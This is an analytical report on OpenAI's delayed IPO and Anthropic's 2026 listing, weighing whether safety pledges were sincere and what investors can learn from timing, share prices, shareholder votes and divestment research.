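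If both valuations exclude the new money, raising $20 billion at the lower one means giving up an extra slice of the company equal to

20 ÷ 1,270 − 20 ÷ 1,420 ≈ 0.17%

That portion is worth about $2 billion. The money OpenAI has not raised matters more, because by July it had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres.

But these costs became visible only after the decision. Private investors had given OpenAI $122 billion in March, so in September the company had good reason to expect that it could raise money easily without listing. An insincere company with the same expectation would also have thought that a delay would cost it little.

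### Other reasons for OpenAI to wait

The 2027 date is older than the safety explanation. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, writes that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. In June, when reports first said that the listing would slip to 2027, the explanation was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. OpenAI's models did not break into Hugging Face until July. Stan adds that this history does not make the safety explanation untrue, and the breach may well have given Altman another reason to keep to the 2027 date.

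OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait. An S-1 published in the autumn would have covered the first half of 2026, when growth slowed, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later acknowledged. Growth picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Deutscher cites a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $50 billion by the end of September, up 77% in a year, whereas Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown more than twelvefold. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. By waiting until 2027, OpenAI can show investors a stronger half-year. This explanation fits the known facts well without assuming that OpenAI was concerned about safety.

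Companies also commonly change their plans when markets fall. The economist Shai Bernstein found in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) that companies that have filed for an IPO are more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index drops over the next two months. Rao described the IPO market as stalling at the end of September and thought that Anthropic's plans looked out of step with it. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83 each, despite volatile technology stocks and worries about an AI bubble (Ruwitch, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, 2026). They closed the first day 17% higher, at $97.17 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The market was therefore open to at least one AI developer in November. OpenAI could not have known that in September, and buyers might have been less keen on a company with slower growth and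 larger losses.

OpenAI could delay its IPO because it had access to private capital. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early talks with investors within about a week of Altman's announcement, and by October people were calling the new money a "bridge" to a later IPO (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round*). OpenAI's access to private capital was more limited than it had hoped, as *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) described in early November.

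Legal trouble is a less convincing explanation. The Hugging Face breach had led to a Senate investigation by 10 September, and a company going public has to tell investors about such risks. But California did not sue OpenAI over the breach until November. The FTC was investigating Anthropic as well, and Anthropic listed anyway.

OpenAI may also have preferred to let Anthropic list first and see what investors would pay. There is little evidence on whether going second helps. RBC Wealth Management's *Anthropic files for IPO before OpenAI* notes that Uber, which listed after its rival Lyft in 2019, ended its first day below its offer price. Lyft fell below its offer price on its second day, so going first offered little protection. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* cautioned in June against making much of the order, because Wall Street already knew both companies well.

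What OpenAI does next should help investors to choose between these explanations.

| Later conduct | If safety was the main reason | If money or markets were the main reason | Record to early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fundraising | Possible, because OpenAI needs money either way | Very likely, and soon | Talks within about a week; $11 billion received by 6 November |
| Use of the time | More people and computing for safety, and slower releases | More effort on sales and profit margins | Mixed |
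| Choice of listing date | OpenAI waits for a published safety milestone | OpenAI waits for good results or a rising market | "Sometime in 2027", with no milestone |

Investors can learn little about OpenAI's motives from the fundraising, because a sincere company would have had the same bills. They can learn more from how OpenAI has used the time, but so far that evidence supports both sides. OpenAI paused training in late September, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and started its pilot with outside evaluators. It also dismissed three safety researchers, released GPT-6.2 Astra and launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. OpenAI's engineers used GPT-6 Cyber to write 948 attacks on the Linux operating system and find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Defenders can use such a model to fix flaws before criminals find them, but selling it does not suggest that OpenAI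 has put commercial work aside.

Tying a listing to a safety milestone would provide the clearest evidence. Altman said OpenAI would list when the business and society were ready, which nobody can check. OpenAI could instead promise not to list until its outside evaluators had published their findings and its Safety and Security Committee had responded. If it listed before then, everyone could see that it had broken the promise.

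### What Anthropic's listing brought

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the IPO and another $26 billion in a private placement, or $107.3 billion in all. That would cover nearly seven more quarters of losses at about $15.9 billion each, the heaviest in the 90-day stress test.

Anthropic is therefore better able to delay a model than it was in October, but it can also use the money to build faster. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the S-1 lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. The entire proceeds would cover about a quarter of those leases.

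The listing also gave outsiders audited accounts, regular financial reports and a legal claim over false statements in the S-1. Investors have none of these for OpenAI for now because it postponed its listing. That makes its safety claims harder to check in one respect, even if it postponed for the sake of safety.

Critics worry more about pressure from shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, "the stock price will react", and investors will have reason to press the company. He also imagined a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra testing, in which the founders and employees could ally to neutralise the Long-Term Benefit Trust's control. All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust.

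Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR, an average of about $44 million each. Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day. An employee with average holdings who sold that much would still lose nearly $4 million if the price then fell by 10%. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expected the new wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". The wealth could also make some employees more independent, since a safety researcher with tens of millions of dollars can afford to resign.

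The listing did not change the directors' duties under public benefit law, and the founders kept control, so some objections overstate the legal change. Tangermann (2026), for example, wrote in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that Anthropic would now answer "first and foremost" to its shareholders. But Tangermann also quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, who said that investors either believe the founders and the trust will balance society's interests or they don't. Experts also told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

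Anthropic has lost some sympathy among people who worry about AI risk because of the listing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Sceptics outside that movement have long suspected that Anthropic's warnings about AI were advertising. In June, days after submitting its draft S-1, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its rivals agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted the old charge of "doom marketing".

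Defenders of the listing can answer that a safety-minded company has to stay at the frontier to influence how others behave, and that this may take more capital than private investors are willing to supply. OpenAI's unfinished funding round gives that argument some support. Buyers also knew about Anthropic's public benefit status, which Axios had predicted might lead some investors to value its shares less. They therefore have less reason to complain if the company misses a target for the sake of safety.

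The defenders gained their best evidence on 30 November, 11 days after the listing, when Anthropic announced its pause in releases and its delay in training. Managers anxious to please the stock market would probably not have done this so soon after listing. But Anthropic had not yet reported a quarter's results as a listed company, and it had already collected the proceeds, so the announcement could no longer lower the offer price. The date of the decision is not public, and Anthropic had warned buyers in the S-1 that it might delay models. Amodei's promise will face a harder test in early 2027, when Anthropic should report its first results as a listed company and, around the same time, has to decide whether to resume training.

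### Whether stock market pressure makes companies less safe

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel tested a version of the critics' argument in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017). They matched the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's injury records for American workplaces with analysts' profit forecasts for the companies that owned them. Managers who expect to miss a forecast narrowly have a reason to raise profits slightly, so companies that just met or barely beat their forecasts probably include many whose managers did so.

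Injury and illness rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or narrowly beat their forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. For a company that would otherwise have 400 injuries a year, that means 20 to 60 more. Caskey and Ozel linked the difference to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and maintenance. The difference was larger where unions were weaker and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims.

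The study was not an experiment, so something else could have caused both the narrow successes and the injuries. Busy periods do not explain the pattern well, because if they had raised both profits and injuries, the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries, and they did not.

In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates fell by more than a tenth after private equity firms bought listed American companies and took them off the stock market. Relief from short-term pressure may explain the fall, though the new owners may also have managed the workplaces better.

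Bernstein's study is the closest to Anthropic's situation because it follows companies that tried to go public. Some withdrew because the Nasdaq fell, which had nothing to do with their own quality, so they are a fair comparison group for those that went ahead. After listing, the quality of companies' own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% relative to companies that stayed private. Many of the best inventors left. Patents don't measure safety, but Anthropic also depends on a small number of researchers whom the listing has made rich.

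A shortage of money can be dangerous too. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rise when companies take on more debt or their cash flow drops, and fall when cash flow improves. That supports Amodei's claim that a stronger financial position helps. It also suggests that staying private will not protect OpenAI from pressure if it keeps making large losses and struggles to raise money.

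Workplace injuries are an imperfect guide to AI safety. They are common enough that a manager who cuts corners can see the effect within months, whereas an AI developer could skip tests for years before a disaster. Injured workers can claim compensation and their unions can object, but most victims of an AI disaster would be outsiders with no such hold over the company. Market pressure might therefore have a larger effect on safety than in Caskey and Ozel's study. But the effect might also be smaller, because Anthropic's founders cannot lose control to disappointed shareholders, as the managers of most listed companies can. Investors can reasonably expect some pressure on safety after a listing, but they cannot work out from these studies how much to expect at Anthropic.

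### How far the timing should move an investor

A rough calculation can show how much OpenAI's other reasons for waiting weaken the evidence from its delay. Suppose that weak accounts, poor markets, legal trouble and a rival's listing each had an independent 25% chance of being enough to make it postpone. An insincere company would then wait with a probability of

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

A sincere company has the same four reasons and, say, a 50% chance of waiting for safety alone:

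1 − 0.75⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 84%

The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which would raise an investor's confidence in OpenAI's sincerity from 40% to 45%. If OpenAI had had only one of the four ordinary reasons to wait, the ratio would have been 2.5 and confidence would have risen to 62.5%. These figures are invented, but OpenAI did have several ordinary reasons to wait.

The same method gives a similarly weak result for Anthropic. If 75% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would have listed in its position, the likelihood ratio is 0.83, and an investor's confidence in its sincerity falls from 40% to about 36%. If Anthropic had turned down a record share sale while buyers were eager, the ratio on these figures would have been 2.5, because few companies indifferent to safety would have done that. The same refusal from OpenAI is weaker evidence because OpenAI was less certain to find buyers.

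The timing of a listing is therefore weak evidence in either case, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. An investor would learn more if OpenAI passed up a favourable market in 2027 because it had not met a published safety milestone, or if Anthropic missed a profit forecast because it was holding back a model.

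## How investors have reacted and what they can do

Investors who expected a real slowdown had a reason to sell shares in companies that would lose business from it. On Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after the pledges, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, closed 3.36% lower. Its market value fell by $176.6 billion, according to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (郑, 2026). Broadcom, Micron and AMD fell by 4% to 5%, and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, fell by 7.25%.

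Shares in some of the chipmakers' biggest customers rose. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that by late morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, although Amazon was down. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told her that a slowdown would hurt sellers of AI infrastructure far more than buyers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and "digest what they have", so their profits would keep growing while their spending fell. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Either explanation could account for the rise in Meta's shares, but Meta would spend less on chips if Luria is right and could spend as much as ever if Ives is.

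Luria doubted that any slowdown had begun because the companies had not announced a moratorium on training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. Chuck Carlson, who runs Horizon Investment Services, wanted to see cancelled orders or construction deals "versus just talk", according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). Both men judged the pledges by costly action.

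The fall was brief. A week later Nvidia's shares were close to their record again (*Nvidia-Aktie*, 2026), and by 5 October they had passed it (Moadel, *Up 28% in 2026, NVIDIA Just Tapped an All-Time High*, 2026). Spending forecasts hardly changed. In mid-September, Bank of America's analysts expected Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to spend around $795 billion in 2026. At the end of October, the projection in Ma's *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (2026) was still nearly $800 billion.

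Alphabet's shares fell about 12% on 29 October, their worst day on record, after the company reported that its cash flow had become more negative and that it would keep spending heavily. The shares had risen in September when investors thought it might spend less. Both moves are consistent with Luria's account.

### How to read a fall in price

To estimate how much a piece of news moved a share, economists calculate its abnormal return:

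abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the wider market

The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 0.48% on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). If Nvidia normally moved in line with the index, its abnormal return was

−3.36% − (−0.48%) = −2.88%.

If it normally moved twice as far as the index, the expected fall would be 0.96% and the abnormal return −2.40%.

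An investor can turn such a figure into a rough probability. Suppose that a real slowdown would cut a chipmaker's value by 30%, and that investors had previously given it almost no chance. An abnormal fall of 3% then implies that they now think it about ten percentage points more likely:

3% ÷ 30% = 10 percentage points

The answer depends heavily on the assumed loss. The same fall implies a rise of 30 points if a slowdown would cut the chipmaker's value by only 10%, but a rise of five points if it would cut the value by 60%. Investors cannot tell from the price alone which assumption is right.

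Even a correct estimate would not be the probability that Amodei or Altman was sincere, because Nvidia would also sell fewer chips if regulators forced a slowdown or if the developers agreed to one only to save money. It might sell just as many if a sincere company moved its chips from capabilities research to safety research. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth told Reuters that a credible safety framework could make long-term investment in data centres easier to justify. If so, a believable pledge could raise chipmakers' share prices.

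Share prices reflect expected profits, but much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who own no shares in its developer or suppliers. Prices are an especially poor guide to the risk of human extinction, because an investor who correctly predicted it would not survive to profit from it.

Other news also moved prices that day. Oil was rising because of conflict in the Middle East, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at 88%. Subtracting the market's return removes only part of these effects, because higher interest rates tend to hurt fast-growing companies more than others. President Trump also called AI's threats to safety "a hoax" that day, which made a government-imposed slowdown look less likely.

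The one-day fall may understate how much the safety debate affected Nvidia's shares. They fell 8.32% over the five trading days that ended on 14 September, and about 5% of that came before Amodei published his essay. Some of this earlier loss may have been a response to previous warnings, including Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares in September, so investors could only trade in companies connected to them. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% in Tokyo, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). But investors had also just learned that OpenAI would not list until 2027, which delayed SoftBank's chance to sell its stake on the stock market. SoftBank's share price doesn't show how much of the fall came from this delay and how much from tech leaders' call to slow AI development.

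### Bargaining before the money arrives

An investor who has judged a company's promises can refuse to buy its shares, sell them, vote, file a proposal, negotiate terms or ask for information. Investors have the most leverage when the company needs new money from them. Anthropic received money from investors who bought shares in its offering, but when they sell those shares on the stock market, the company receives nothing.

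In a private funding round, a large investor can write its conditions into the contract. It could pay in instalments, with each one due only after outside evaluators confirm that the company has run the tests it promised. AI developers do accept money with conditions. Google, for example, has the right to tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and an investor could attach a safety condition in the same way. OpenAI was still trying to complete its funding round in early December, so its prospective investors were in a good position to ask for such terms. A small buyer of listed shares can't negotiate them and has to rely on votes and public requests.

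### What shareholders have voted on

Shareholders at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta voted on at least ten proposals about AI in 2026, the first time the number reached double digits. Average support was 7.6%, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks shareholders are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution.

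The table gives recent results. For the two companies controlled by their founders, it also includes estimates of support among the other shareholders. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), and Microsoft published its own figures.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal sought | Votes in favour | Support without founders' or insiders' special shares |
|---|---|---|---|
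| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | Up to 37.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | Up to 28.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | Up to 11.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on data used for AI | 10.2% | About 26% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 13.4% | No special shares |
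| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on human rights checks | 26.3% | No special shares |

The Alphabet estimates assume that insiders voted all their ten-vote shares against the proposals. If they did not, support among other shareholders was lower than estimated. The Meta estimate divides 10.2% by the 39.2% of votes that Zuckerberg does not control, which assumes that all shareholders voted.

Founders with voting control can defeat a proposal even when nearly every other shareholder supports it. In June, a proposal to give each Alphabet share one vote won 31.1% of the votes overall, but up to 96% of those cast by shareholders without the special shares that carry extra votes. It could pass only if the founders agreed to give up their control.

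But founder control doesn't explain all the defeats. Microsoft has no controlling founder, and its shareholders still rejected the AI data proposal by more than six to one. The proposals in the table had little to do with the September pledges. None included a request to test models for dangerous abilities or to give anyone the power to delay a release, so the results are weak evidence of how shareholders would vote on such a request.

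A company may respond to a proposal even if it fails. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject the proposal about its audit committee. But Alphabet created the new committee eight months before the vote, so it may have planned to do so anyway.

Microsoft's shareholders are due to vote again on a proposal about human rights checks on 8 December 2026. It asks the company to assess whether customers, such as armed forces, misuse its AI and cloud services. The 56 investors who filed it hold more than $300 million of shares, nearly four times as much as last year's filers held, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

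Shareholders may soon find it harder to get a proposal onto the ballot. Rule 14a-8 determines when a company must include shareholders' proposals in the voting materials it sends out. On 16 September, the SEC (2026) proposed rescinding the rule, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority, and leaving the matter to state law and companies' governing documents. Opponents were still lobbying Congress against the change on 1 December (McRitchie, 2026, *Lobby Day*). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

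Anthropic's new shareholders could ask it for a similar assurance. Under the current rule, they must hold shares for at least a year before filing a shareholder proposal, so people who bought at the November listing cannot file until November 2027. The rule may no longer exist by then.

### Selling or staying

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argued in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that selling shares for ethical reasons barely affects companies. When some investors refuse to hold a share, others have to hold more of it, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. This raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to raise money. The increase depends on how much money the objectors control, how much of the market the targeted companies make up, and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market. Using realistic figures for all three, Berk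 and van Binsbergen found an effect too small to change what companies invest in. They recommended that investors who care about a company's conduct keep their shares and use their votes.

If divestment raised an AI company's cost of capital by 0.01 percentage points, a $10 billion data centre would have to earn an extra $1 million a year, which would hardly stop the company from building it.

*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling shares and boycotting companies with shareholder voting. In their model, if most investors care even slightly about harm to others, voting leads companies to do what is best for society. Selling shares does so only if everyone cares a great deal, because selfish investors buy the shares that others sell.

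Shareholders who care only slightly about strangers can still have reason to vote for a safety measure. In a hypothetical vote, a measure would cost a company $1 billion in profit and prevent $5 billion of expected harm to outsiders. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000 if it passed. A shareholder with that stake who expected to cast the deciding vote would support the measure even if they valued preventing a dollar of harm to strangers at far less than a cent.

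That result depends on shareholders being able to win votes, and the founders of Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic can outvote them. At companies that no founder controls, shareholders have sometimes beaten management. In 2021 the small fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the shares, because much larger funds voted with it. Broccardo and her colleagues found that if most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither generally produces the best result for society.

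Defenders of divestment can point to companies that depend on a few sources of funding. The coal companies in Green and Vallée's study did not fully replace the bank loans they lost, and they became more likely to close coal plants. A developer raising tens of billions privately looks more like those borrowers than like a listed company with millions of potential shareholders. In *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2022), Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier suggested that investors could instead avoid a harmful industry in general but buy shares in companies that reform, which gives managers a reason to improve. An investor could similarly invest only in AI developers that admit independent evaluators, although a company might then admit them just to attract investment.

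Withholding money can also backfire. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023) that heavily polluting firms polluted more when their cost of capital rose. An AI company short of cash might likewise cut spending on testing before it cut spending on training. An investor who refuses to fund a careless AI company should therefore say what the company would have to change to get the money.

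### Which evidence suits which investor

An investor who wants only returns should focus on what predicts revenue, costs and accidents. Compute commitments, cash and past incidents are better predictors of these than a chief executive's sincerity. If the investor concludes that a pledge is empty, that may even be a reason to buy, provided the price does not already reflect it and the risk of a disaster is acceptable.

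A church endowment needs to know whether the company deceived people, so it should compare each promise with later versions and look at how the company treated employees who objected. If it finds deception, it may not want to profit from it. Selling then makes sense even if Berk and van Binsbergen are right that divestment affects a company's cost of capital too little to change its investment decisions.

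Diversified funds have more reason to ask who can stop a dangerous release and whether the company supports rules that would also bind its rivals. Many track an index and cannot easily sell, so they have to use their votes. They should also be wary of treating a higher share price as proof of good management, since the gain may come from risks that the rest of their portfolio bears.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can see how much computing power the developers they back rent from them. The three companies profit from those rentals, so other investors should not treat their continued funding as an endorsement of a developer's safety practices.

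### Six things to ask for

Any investor can ask a company for information, and a large fund can ask publicly. These requests would make safety commitments easier to check:

1. When did each frontier training run start, pause and finish, and when did staff first use the model? The dates would show whether a company that releases models more slowly is also building them more slowly.
2. How did the company divide its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers in each quarter? If an auditor checked the figures against a fixed definition, investors could rule out a convenient week or a relabelled project.
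3. How long did testers have with the near-final version of each model, and what did the company remove from their reports? The answer would help to settle whether outside evaluation was thorough or rushed.
4. How often did anyone refuse or delay approval for a release, and how often did someone else override them? Investors would learn whether people with the formal power to stop a release ever use it.
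5. What would trigger each conditional promise, has that happened, and who decided? This would separate a promise that is not yet due from a broken one.
6. Which AI bills did the company or its trade associations support or oppose, and what amendments did they seek? Investors could then check whether the company wants rules that bind everyone or only says so.

A company might reasonably withhold some details about its training runs to protect trade secrets, but that would be a weak reason to hide its position on a public bill or how often an executive overrode a safety decision. Investors should ask listed companies to disclose both in their annual reports, where false statements carry more legal risk.
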